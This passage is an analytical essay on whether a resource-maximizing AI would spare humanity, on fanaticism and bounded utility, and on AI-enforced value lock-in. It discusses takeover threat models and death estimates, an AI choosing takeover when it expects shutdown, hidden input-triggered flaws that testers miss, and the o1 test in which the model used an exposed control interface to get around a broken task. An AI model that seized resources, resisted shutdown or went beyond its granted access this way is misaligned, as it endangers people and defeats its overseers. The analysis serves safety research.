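Sparing Earth would deprive the agent of very little matter and light. The main loss would be delay, though leaving a gap in the mirrors to let sunlight reach Earth would cause very little of it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so the gap would slow Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year mirror project by less than half a second. Protecting Earth's air and oceans from heavy industry nearby would cause a longer delay.

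In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the AI would close the gap anyway. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares asking the AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. An AI that places no value on life on Earth does slightly better with the extra light, so it takes it. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI did value people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output.

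Some argue that an AI would trade with people instead of taking their resources, because under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that the law compares trading with leaving each other alone and does not cover taking the other party's land. For trade to be the better option for the AI, people would have to make something with Earth's sunlight that the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. That seems very unlikely for an AI able to build mirrors around a star, so the argument from trade is the weakest reply.

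A much stronger reply is that an AI might spare people because it cares about them slightly. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by MIRI's Nate Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more than that on many things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well. Christiano argues that if an AI's preferences are at all messy, even a tiny wish for people to live or die would outweigh the extra resources. Suppose that the AI values its share of the universe at 1 and the survival of humanity at w. If sparing people delays it by a month, it spares them whenever w is more than about 1.5 × 10^-11.

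Soares replied that the post concerned an AI wholly indifferent to people, and that making an AI care even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. An AI might value something resembling people and replace us with it. Soares also argued that humans left alone could build a rival AI, which would give an indifferent AI a reason to remove them. Another commenter answered that the AI could assign several AI guards to every person and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

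Christiano still put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might fight each other, or because weak ones might need to kill people to win. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of people would die and the chance of extinction would be 25 per cent. It puts the delay from keeping people alive at probably under a month, and lists conditions under which slight concern for people would fail to protect them. An impatient AI might value a month far more highly than in the table. Competing AIs might be unable to agree to slow down, and then a month's delay could lose one of them most of its share. An AI might also honour a slight concern in whatever way uses the fewest resources, which might look grim to the people concerned, such as keeping them in shelters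 while industry boils the oceans.

### Whether AI systems are maximizers

All of this assumes an AI that wants ever more resources. Yudkowsky defends that assumption with an incident from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found an exposed control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training models to be this persistent, because persistence helps solve hard problems.

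The incident is good evidence of persistence, but the task had an end, so we cannot infer from it whether the model would keep acquiring resources once nothing remained to be done. Yudkowsky himself warns that we cannot infer much about an agent's wishes from its behaviour if nobody has ever offered it the universe. This applies to modest systems as much as to persistent ones.

He also argues that an AI content with a modest result might build a maximizer to achieve it, since that would satisfy its goal too. It might, but an agent equally content with many plans has no particular reason to choose that one, and a slight dislike of risk would give it a reason not to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues, without assuming that agents maximize a utility function, that capable agents with problematic objectives may have incentives to disempower people.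 An AI could therefore be dangerous without being an agent that would take the last of Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that training may leave an AI with a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals, and that a single goal that always benefits from more energy would be enough to make it enclose the Sun. This is plausible, since the AI would use whatever energy its other goals left over for that one. But the jumble could also include a weak preference for existing people to go on living, which would be enough to spare them if doing so took only about 10^-11 of the AI's resources. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which goals the AI would have, and whether it would care about actual people or about something that resembles them but takes fewer resources.

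## Goals without an upper limit in a finite universe

A resource-linear goal has no highest level of fulfilment, because for any number of paperclips there is a larger one. But the matter within reach is finite, and if dark energy is constant, the computing that this matter can power is finite too. An agent certain of both facts would behave exactly as if its utility had a maximum, since only outcomes it thinks possible affect its choices. The fastest probes could reach enough matter for about 7 × 10^121 erasures, so an agent that valued erasures linearly would give up a guaranteed 10^100 erasures for any chance of the full amount better than about 1 in 7 × 10^21. An agent that is less than certain about physics may have no maximum.

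### A physical ceiling on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that physics limits how much there can be of anything anyone could value. At 2 per cent annual growth, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. Nothing leaving Earth could get much beyond the Milky Way in that time, and the galaxy and its surroundings have a mass of about 3 × 10^42 kilograms. If all of that mass were immediately turned into people who each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year, their total output over 100,000 years would be about $4 × 10^51, a return of only 0.08 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest today. The volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, so economic growth cannot stay exponential.

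The argument then extends from goods to value of any kind. Valuing things means ranking states of the world, and a finite region with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Jacob Bekenstein's bound, which limits the information in a sphere in proportion to its radius times its energy, allows about 8 × 10^121 bits in the reachable universe. The number of possible states is 2 to that power, so the best state is a finite number of steps above the worst. For the Milky Way alone, Sandberg and Manheim use a larger figure, 10^134 bits, found by multiplying a limit for one cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. The limit grows with surface area rather than volume, which gives about 4 × 10^111 bits for a sphere 100,000 light years across, but their conclusion holds for any finite number.

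Some people consider one good infinitely better than another, so that no number of blueberries would make up for losing a banana. The matter in the Milky Way would make about 6 × 10^45 half-gram blueberries. Valuing a banana at one more blueberry than that leads to exactly the same choices without using infinity. If there are three such goods and at most M of each, the weights 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² work in the same way. (Sandberg and Manheim give M² + 1 as the last weight, which is slightly too small. With M = 10, ten of each lesser good would be worth 120 and one of the best good only 101.)

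Current physics may be wrong, but Sandberg and Manheim reply that new theories usually refine old ones, and that the revolutions of the twentieth century added limits, such as the speed of light. Settlement could go on forever only if several independent findings were all wrong, because the universe's expansion would have to stop accelerating and matter would have to last. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) also raises the possibility that no measurable quantity can grow without limit in our universe.

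Sandberg and Manheim also argue that an agent should ignore any outcome so unlikely that no possible evidence could convince it that the outcome had happened. They estimate that evidence can never be stronger than odds of about e^(10^123) to 1. This cutoff excludes almost nothing, since probabilities of 10^-20 and even 10^-10,000 are far above it. They concede in their conclusion that any chance of their being wrong would make the expected value infinite.

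### Betting on other physics

That concession matters a great deal for an expected-utility maximizer, because it has to weigh every theory of physics it gives some credence to, not only the best current one. Some of these theories are not far-fetched. For example, dark energy may be changing, and under the conditions Freese and Kinney describe, that might allow computing to continue forever.

Creating a universe is much less likely to work. In 1990 the physicists Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven calculated that a tiny bubble of a special kind of vacuum might tunnel into a new expanding universe. It would look like a black hole from outside, and its maker could never go in and come back. The attempt would appeal only to an agent that could influence what developed inside and whose goal counts what happens in places it can never see.

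Suppose the orderly policy of the previous section would yield 10^100 units of whatever the agent wants, with certainty. A research programme in exotic physics would use up all the same resources and has a 10^-20 chance of yielding 10^200 units. If it fails, the agent gets nothing. The expected yield is

10^-20 × 10^200 = 10^180,

which is 10^80 times the certain amount. The agent would choose the research programme even if the chance of success were barely above 10^-100. In all but one case in 10^20, it would end up with nothing.

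The maximizer needs only one theory whose payoff outweighs its improbability, even though nobody can estimate such probabilities and the example may seem invented. Stating a larger payoff makes a theory hardly any more complicated. The chance need not be tiny, either. In an online discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper *The Upper Limit of Value*, a reader put the chance that physics permits infinities at more than 0.1 per cent and thought this too likely to ignore.

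Infinite payoffs raise a further problem, because in the usual arithmetic of infinity a 10^-20 chance of an infinite payoff is worth the same as a 10^-50 chance. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey ordinary arithmetic, so half the chance has half the value. The agent could then compare such gambles, but it would still prefer them to any guaranteed finite payoff. An infinite universe is less of a problem if the agent can affect only a finite part of it. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* argues that many ways of extending theories of value to infinite cases still give usable rankings under that condition.

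### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Philosophers call an agent fanatical if, for any certain payoff and any probability above zero, it would give up the certain payoff for that probability of some large enough prize. Every expected-utility maximizer whose utility has no upper bound is fanatical. If the certain payoff has utility v, and the gamble succeeds with probability p and has utility 0 otherwise, the agent prefers the gamble whenever the prize has utility greater than v/p.

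*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives an example based on Dyson's work. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter in which an electron is paired with its antiparticle. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might let blissful minds exist forever. A fanatical donor funds the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

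Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but works less than once in 10^21 times. Most people find it absurd to accept all the swaps, yet it is hard to avoid doing so when each one looks worthwhile.

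Someone who wants to avoid the last ticket must either refuse one of the bargains or deny that "better than" carries over from one bargain to the next. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a bargain timidity and show that it leads to other problems. If value has an upper limit, how much a good deed adds depends on how close the world is to that limit, and therefore on events in distant galaxies that nobody here can affect. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

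The simple rule of ignoring every outcome with a probability below some threshold also fails. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore all of them. Refined versions avoid this but still treat a chance just above the threshold very differently from one just below it.

Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, but every possible prize is finite, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would swap any prize it won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatical theories other than expected utility face much the same problem.

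### When expected utility has no value

An agent with unbounded utility may run into this problem even if nobody offers it a gamble. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. List the programs in order. The agent's probabilities may shrink along the list, but by assumption they stay above some positive amount that a computer could calculate.
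2. The largest output among the first n programs grows faster than anything a computer could calculate. Mathematicians call this busy-beaver growth.
3. So again and again along the list there is an environment whose utility is larger than 1 divided by its probability.
4. Each such environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility, or subtracts at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a value.

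A computable utility function therefore gives every option a definite expected utility only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Such an agent therefore has no basis for preferring launching probes to doing nothing.

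The agent could avoid the problem by giving zero probability to physics without limits. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so it would go on believing in the limits even if it saw something break them. The problem may also not arise for a paperclip maximizer, because the 2009 theorem covers only goals about what the agent perceives, and a paperclip maximizer cares about the paperclips themselves. De Blanc suspects, however, that the argument extends to some other goals. Bounding the utility function seems to be the simplest remedy. A real machine would have to cut off the expected-utility sum somewhere, and its choices could depend on where.

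### What a gambler would do with a galaxy

At first, a fanatical agent might act just like an orderly one. Large experiments need matter and energy, so it would launch probes and guard the resources they claimed. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that whatever helps human civilization survive and flourish probably also puts it in the best position to find unlimited value, if there is any.

In the example above, research used up all the agent's resources. Suppose instead that the agent can devote a share s of them to research and the rest to ordinary use, and that the chance of success is 10^-20 × (1 − e^(−s/c)), where c is the share that gives about 63 per cent of the maximum chance. The agent keeps adding to the research until another unit spent there would gain less than ordinary use, which happens at s = c(184 + ln(1/c)).

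| Share that buys 63% of the best chance | Share the agent spends on research |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | everything |

The agent would not necessarily put most of its resources into projects that are unlikely to succeed. It would do so if devoting more resources to research kept raising the chance of success even slightly, because the possible gain is so large that tiny improvements justify the resources used.

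Failure would discourage the agent only slowly. If each failed experiment halved its estimate of the chance of success, it would give up after 266 failures in a row, when the chance fell below 10^-100. If the prize were infinite, it would never give up. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who have reached the limits of technology and must choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they may keep spending resources on the search even as they become ever more certain that it is hopeless. By the same arithmetic, the agent would run an experiment that was almost sure to destroy everything it had.

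### Endless postponement

An agent can also lack a best plan because it can always do better by waiting longer. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, posed this problem for a fund that earns interest. Whatever closing date its founder picks, a later one would have helped more people, but a fund that never closes helps nobody. *The philanthropist's paradox* suggests spending the money once there is enough to solve all the world's problems, though this fails if the cost of solving them grows faster than the fund. If a goal's value increases linearly with resources, there is no such stopping point.

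Once the sky is the only place left to put entropy, an agent saving energy for a colder sky could keep waiting forever, since each delay would let it do more with the same energy. If dark energy is constant, this problem nearly disappears, because the sky cools toward a minimum temperature. The sky never quite reaches that minimum, so in principle waiting always helps a little, but any steady loss of energy soon outweighs the gain. Suppose the agent's protons decay with a lifetime of 2.4 × 10^34 years, and the difference between the sky's temperature and the minimum shrinks by a factor of e every 17.5 billion years. About a trillion years after the sky has cooled to twice the minimum temperature, the yearly gain from cooling falls below the yearly loss from decay, and the agent should start using its energy.

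If the sky's temperature has no minimum, the incentive to wait lasts much longer. If dark energy fades to nothing, the temperature falls as t^(−2/3), so waiting eight times as long lets the same energy do four times as much computation. With the same rate of matter decay, the value of the stored energy is proportional to t^(2/3)e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime of matter. It peaks at two-thirds of τ, or 1.6 × 10^34 years. If matter never decays and nothing else is lost, there is no best time to use the energy, because waiting longer always increases its value.

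Using energy gradually does not fully resolve the paradox. If the agent uses half of its remaining energy each time the temperature halves, it erases the same number of bits at every stage, and the total grows without limit. If it uses only a fifth each time, each stage erases 1.6 times as many bits as the one before, and if it uses a tenth, 1.8 times as many. A plan that uses a smaller fraction always erases more bits in the end, unless the fraction is zero, in which case it erases none. An agent that treats all these infinite totals as equal can choose any of them. If it uses hyperreal numbers to compare them, a smaller nonzero fraction is always better, so no plan is best and the paradox returns.

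Giving a goal an upper limit does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward is always below 1, but pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is optimal. The paper guarantees an optimal policy by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events after a late enough time can change utility only slightly. The button violates this condition because an agent that has waited a billion steps may still end up with almost 1 or with nothing. In the paper's setting, where each step offers finitely many actions and observations, continuity also implies that utility is bounded.

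### Goals with an upper limit

A bounded goal can stop an agent from taking long shots, but only if its utility levels off at a small enough amount. Suppose the agent's utility from x units is x/(x + h), which approaches 1 as x grows and equals one half at x = h. In the earlier choice between a certain 10^100 units and a 10^-20 chance of 10^200, the gamble has an expected utility of about 10^-20 whether h is 10^90 or 10^150. The certain option has a utility of almost 1 if h is 10^90, so the agent declines the gamble, but only about 10^-50 if h is 10^150, so the agent takes it.

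An agent whose utility has an upper limit can make strange choices near that limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the limit, the agent prefers the first bet, because the extra second of misery outweighs a happy life 10^70 times as long. One may accept this drawback to avoid fanaticism.

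An upper limit on utility does not make an agent stop gathering resources either. Bostrom's machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recheck its count. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more general version of the problem, in which a utopia's historians cannot quite rule out that the records of a happy past are forged. If the past was good, the world's value is already near its limit and further benefits add almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore pass up a benefit to everyone for one that helps only a few people, and only if the records are forged. Similarly, an AI that had almost certainly met its goal could spend most of its effort on the unlikely ways it might have failed, unless doing so was in some way bad by its own standards.

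### Making an AI cautious about resources

Designers could use the same mathematics to make an AI less inclined to seize power. Suppose an AI can have one unit of resources for certain by cooperating, or try to take over and gain 10^20 units with probability p. If its utility is linear in resources, it attempts a takeover whenever p is above 10^-20. If its utility is x/(x + 1), cooperating has a utility of one half, and it attempts a takeover only if p is above one half.

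This protection depends on the AI being certain to receive something if it doesn't attempt a takeover. If the same AI expected to be switched off and left with nothing, it would attempt a takeover however small its chance of success, unless failure was worse for it than being switched off. The shape of the utility function is also hard to check. An AI with utility x/(1 + x/10^30), where x is the amount of resources, behaves almost exactly like one with utility linear in resources at any stakes engineers could offer in a test. The reverse problem is worse, because good behaviour over small amounts does not show whether the utility curve stays flat at 10^40.

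Training might also leave an AI with many goals, as Yudkowsky expects. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that an agent combining several utility functions in a natural way must maximize a weighted sum of them. If one utility function is unbounded, the sum is too, however small that function's weight. A designer would therefore have to limit the total.

Wyeth and Hutter examine a different kind of caution in a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a while, so its probabilities add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter explore treating it as ignorance, where the agent judges each plan by the worst possible way of assigning the missing probability.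 They admit that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

One of their examples shows that this pessimism can give little protection. At each step an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky one that gives 2 but has an even chance of ending everything first. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the agent assumes no reward after an ending, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The pessimistic agent instead assumes that every missing step gives the worst reward on its list, which contains only 1 and 2. It therefore counts each missing step as 1, values the risky plan at 4/3, and chooses it.

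## How long a fixed goal could be kept in force

A trillion-year plan works only if the agent still has the same goal at the end. Governments and religions have rarely kept their founders' aims intact for even a few centuries. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it possible to keep goals intact for far longer.

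Under the report's definition, a feature of the world is locked in from a certain moment if people had good reason before then to be unsure how it would turn out in the long run, and much less reason afterwards. Human extinction would count, as would a single goal coming to govern a civilization. A feature can be locked in even if people could still change it, as long as they are unlikely to.

### Why machines might manage it

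Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They list what has ended regimes in the past and ask whether each cause would still apply.

| What has ended regimes | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from outside | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A single world government |
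| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems that do not age |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Reaching the point where no major inventions remain |
| Revolt by supporters | Military coups | AI soldiers and officials that share the regime's goal |

Ageing may matter less than the other factors. The report cites an analysis by Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

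A written constitution can't settle questions its writers never considered, so the report suggests storing the goal in a mind. The founders would train an AI on their aims and discuss many difficult cases with it, and their institution would keep copies in many places. For each hard question, it would start a fresh copy, whose views would have had no time to change. It would also keep resetting its working AI systems to a tested state and use other systems to check them.

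Keeping a fixed goal in force would require solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but only for AI about as capable as people. The institution enforcing the goal would also need the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military power. It would then have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it does not control. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing to match one human brain would have cost about $88,000 a year, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade.

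Given these conditions, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could halt all change. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. These estimates concern feasibility, and the report says little about whether anyone would do it.

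### How many copies it takes

The mathematics behind the long-lived guard machines described earlier also applies to copies of a goal. Suppose each copy has a probability q of being lost in any year, losses are independent, and the agent replaces lost copies from the survivors at the end of each year.

1. All n copies are lost in the same year with probability q^n.
2. If n never changes, the chance of lasting T years is (1 − q^n)^T, or about e^(−Tq^n). This falls to zero as T grows, so no fixed number of copies lasts forever.
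3. Let the number of copies grow with the year t as n = c ln t / ln(1/q). The chance of losing everything in year t is then q^n = t^(−c).
4. If c is greater than 1, these chances add up to a finite total over all time, so the goal has some chance of lasting forever. If c is 1, they add up to infinity, and the goal is certain to be lost eventually.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved this result.

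Suppose a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, and the agent keeps six copies for the first million years. The chance of losing all six in a given year is 10^-12, so the risk over the million years is one in a million. The agent adds a seventh copy and keeps seven until year 10^7, then eight until year 10^8, and so on. Each period is ten times as long as the one before, but its yearly risk is a hundred times smaller, so it adds a tenth as much risk. The total over all time is about 1.1 in a million. The agent needs 14 copies when the last ordinary stars go out and 35 by the shortest proton lifetime that experiments allow.

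Krauss and Starkman objected that Dyson's hibernating society would depend on alarm clocks, and that "Statistically all alarm clocks eventually fail". Any fixed number of clocks will eventually fail, but a slowly growing number that repair one another need not. The growth can't go on forever, because reachable matter is finite. But with such slow growth, a thousand clocks would be enough until year 10^1000, and other limits would apply long before then.

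If the yearly chance of loss falls over time, the agent needs fewer copies. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if this chance falls faster than 1/t, even a single copy has some chance of lasting forever. Accidents may well become rarer as stars burn out, though quantum tunnelling would still damage any machine at a steady rate.

### What the upkeep uses

Keeping the copies accurate uses very little negentropy. Suppose the goal and the minds that interpret it take up 10^16 bits, a little over a petabyte, and the agent keeps 100 copies. If one bit in 10^11 flips each day, roughly the rate in ordinary computer memory, the agent has to correct 10 million flips a day. At that error rate, the compressed record of each correction takes about 38 bits, so the agent has to erase about 1.4 × 10^11 bits a year.

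Over 2.4 × 10^34 years, the lower bound on the proton's lifetime, this comes to about 3 × 10^45 erasures. They would use the mass-energy of about a thousand tonnes of matter with the sky at its present temperature, or of a few grams with the sky at 10^-8 kelvin. In a similar time, the supercluster-sized computer described earlier could erase about 10^90 bits.

Rebuilding the hardware uses far more energy. If each copy sits in a thousand-tonne machine and one machine in a hundred fails each year, the agent rebuilds one machine a year. At a million joules per kilogram, the energy needed to melt and recast steel, the total energy used over the same period is equivalent to about an eighth of the Sun's mass. That is only about 10^-16 of the ordinary matter in a supercluster.

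A resource-linear agent would accept this use of resources. If it faced a 1 per cent chance of losing its goal, and with it everything it would have achieved, it would give up almost 1 per cent of its resources to remove the risk. So the energy and matter required are not what makes lock-in difficult.

### What copying cannot fix

Adding copies gives no protection against a shared design flaw, a computer attack or a war that destroys all of them at once.

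| How long the goal must last (years) | Copies needed if failures are independent | Highest yearly chance of losing all copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6 | 10^-7 |
| 10^9 | 8 | 10^-10 |
| 10^14 | 10 | 10^-15 |
| 2.4 × 10^34 | 21 | 4 × 10^-36 |

The second column assumes that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and keeps the total risk below one in a million. The last column allows a 10 per cent risk over the whole period. The number of copies hardly changes from row to row, while the tolerable yearly chance of a shared failure falls in inverse proportion to the length of the period. No test could show that a machine's yearly risk was below 10^-35, so claims about the longest periods depend on having thought of every shared cause of failure.

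A partial link between copies does much less harm. If nine-tenths of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent, Sandberg and Armstrong's formula implies that the agent needs 130 copies to be as safe as with 14 independent ones. They also consider faults in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. The agent can duplicate that system too, and then the system that looks after the duplicates. They expect shared external risks to dominate eventually, whatever the agent does, and call the decay of matter the ultimate such risk.

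Error correction can keep a stored goal the same bit for bit, but it can't guarantee that an agent will apply the goal as its founders would have. For example, a rule that gives every person one vote has no clear meaning once someone can make a million copies of a person. An institution enforcing the goal can ask a fresh copy of a founder's mind, but that copy must first learn about the new situation, and its verdict may depend on who explains it and in what order. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing many copies in different ways and comparing their answers. This helps against random mistakes, but not against a flaw in the founder's mind that leads every copy to accept the same bad argument.

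An institution that fears such arguments could ban philosophy, and even technological progress, to keep unfamiliar questions from coming up. But if it stopped progress too early, it could not leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, and it might be weak when it met another civilization. The ban could therefore make the goal nearly safe for a million years but prevent it from lasting a trillion, unless the institution had already settled space.

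The goal could also drift when an institution replaces its AI systems with new ones. If the new systems were more capable, the institution would have to test them with weaker ones, a problem it could avoid by never improving its AI. Even equally capable testers may miss a system that behaves badly only when it sees an input they could not produce, such as the factors of a particular huge number. Inspecting the system's internal workings might reveal this flaw, but Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how readable advanced AI will be.

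Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could also come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered, but it seems unstable if each copy wants to be the only one in charge. AI systems that all want the same state of the world would not have this problem.

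### Colonies that cannot correct each other

Distance makes a goal harder to correct long before the clusters lose contact. Light travels slightly faster than a probe, so for about three and a half billion years after launch, a correction sent at light speed could reach every galaxy that the fastest coasting probes can. After that, the farthest colonies are out of range, and the others receive corrections later and later. Once neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact, 100 to 175 billion years from now, no correction can pass between them. Krauss and Starkman calculate that after a little more than two trillion years, even gamma rays from beyond the local supercluster would be stretched to wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so colonies in different clusters could not even find out whether the others still had the same goal.

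The founders must therefore settle the goal, or a procedure for revising it, before the probes leave. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization unsure of its values should make room for several theories of what is valuable, since it can't renegotiate the plan after the colonies leave. If the colonies accept later corrections by radio, anyone able to forge the founders' messages could change the goal of a whole galaxy. Colonies with the same goal might also come to pursue it in different ways. Finnveden and colleagues propose that every colony carry an identical procedure for settling such differences if two colonies meet.

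Separation limits the damage from drift. Suppose an agent settles 4.1 billion galaxies, all those within range of its fastest probes, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning the goal. The chance that all of them keep it is less than 2 per cent, but the agent expects to lose only a billionth of its galaxies. A flaw present in all the probes at launch would be much worse, because it would affect every galaxy, and many of them might be out of reach by the time anyone noticed.

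The distance that keeps corrections from reaching an isolated cluster also keeps out invaders. According to Finnveden and colleagues, if a single institution controls a cluster when the isolation begins, it will never face outside interference again. MacAskill argues that lasting control might come much earlier if a star system is far easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever received the stars when people first divided them up, whether by auction, treaty or first arrival, could then keep them indefinitely.

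Until then, a colony that drifts towards expansion for its own sake could overrun its neighbours. Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) examines whether good values are inherently disadvantaged against "locust-like" ones. Hanson's frontier shows how this could happen, because colonists who pause to do anything but launch more ships fall behind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a reason for optimism. If AI systems can be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, a patient colony could expand as fast as a locust-like one and pursue its own goal afterwards. This works for a resource-linear goal, but less well for one that forbids some of the fastest ways to expand, such as stripping inhabited planets.

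### How likely lock-in is, and who would want it

Lock-in was a weak point in Holden Karnofsky's argument that this might be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that the discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later report with Finnveden and Shulman filled much of that gap, but it mainly addressed what is possible.

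The report offers one general argument that lock-in is likely. If a society has a constant chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent a century, the chance of avoiding lock-in for 100,000 years is less than one in 20,000. The argument depends heavily on the state being permanent. If a locked-in society had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking out each century, the world would be locked in about 91 per cent of the time, but each lock-in would last only 100,000 years on average.

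MacAskill makes a stronger claim about our own time, in an essay answering the objection that, apart from causing or preventing extinction, nothing people do now will affect the far future because the effects will fade. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, and attributes most of that to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. Reducing it by a third narrows the typical spread, its square root, by only about 18 per cent, so most of the uncertainty would remain. MacAskill presents the figure as a personal judgement, not a calculation.

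A ruler could start with imperfect control and make it more secure over time. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Reaching 10^14 years this way takes about 43 doublings. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all would be about one in ten. If its risk of losing power instead started at 5 per cent and halved each period, the chance would be about 90 per cent. So for the government to have a good chance of lasting that long, the risk per period has to keep shrinking, as it does for an agent that keeps adding copies. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this, including better forecasting, fewer new inventions and a population designed to be loyal.

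Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this idea in his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published on Overcoming Bias as *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He accepts that the future could be very large and that preventing extinction matters a great deal, but disputes that an immortal AI would freeze values forever. His objection is fair, because a machine that never wears out can still learn and change its values. The case for lock-in therefore has to rest on the resetting, testing and supervision that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and they admit that they are less certain about this part than about storing information or suppressing rivals.

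Lock-in could also happen without anyone seeking it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used mathematical analysis and simulation to model how a population's norms change when its members use AI frequently. They found a risk of value lock-in, most prominently when the AI's alignment does not adapt to changing norms. Their model covers social norms among people, not cosmic timescales, but it suggests that a company could slow moral change simply by training its models on the norms of a particular year.

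Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what is locked in and by whom. MacAskill worries most about a dictator, partly because people who seek that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and partly because a dictator never has to hear opposing views. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it would not need to spy on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that AI could let countries make commitments that nobody can revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so also hurts the country that made it.

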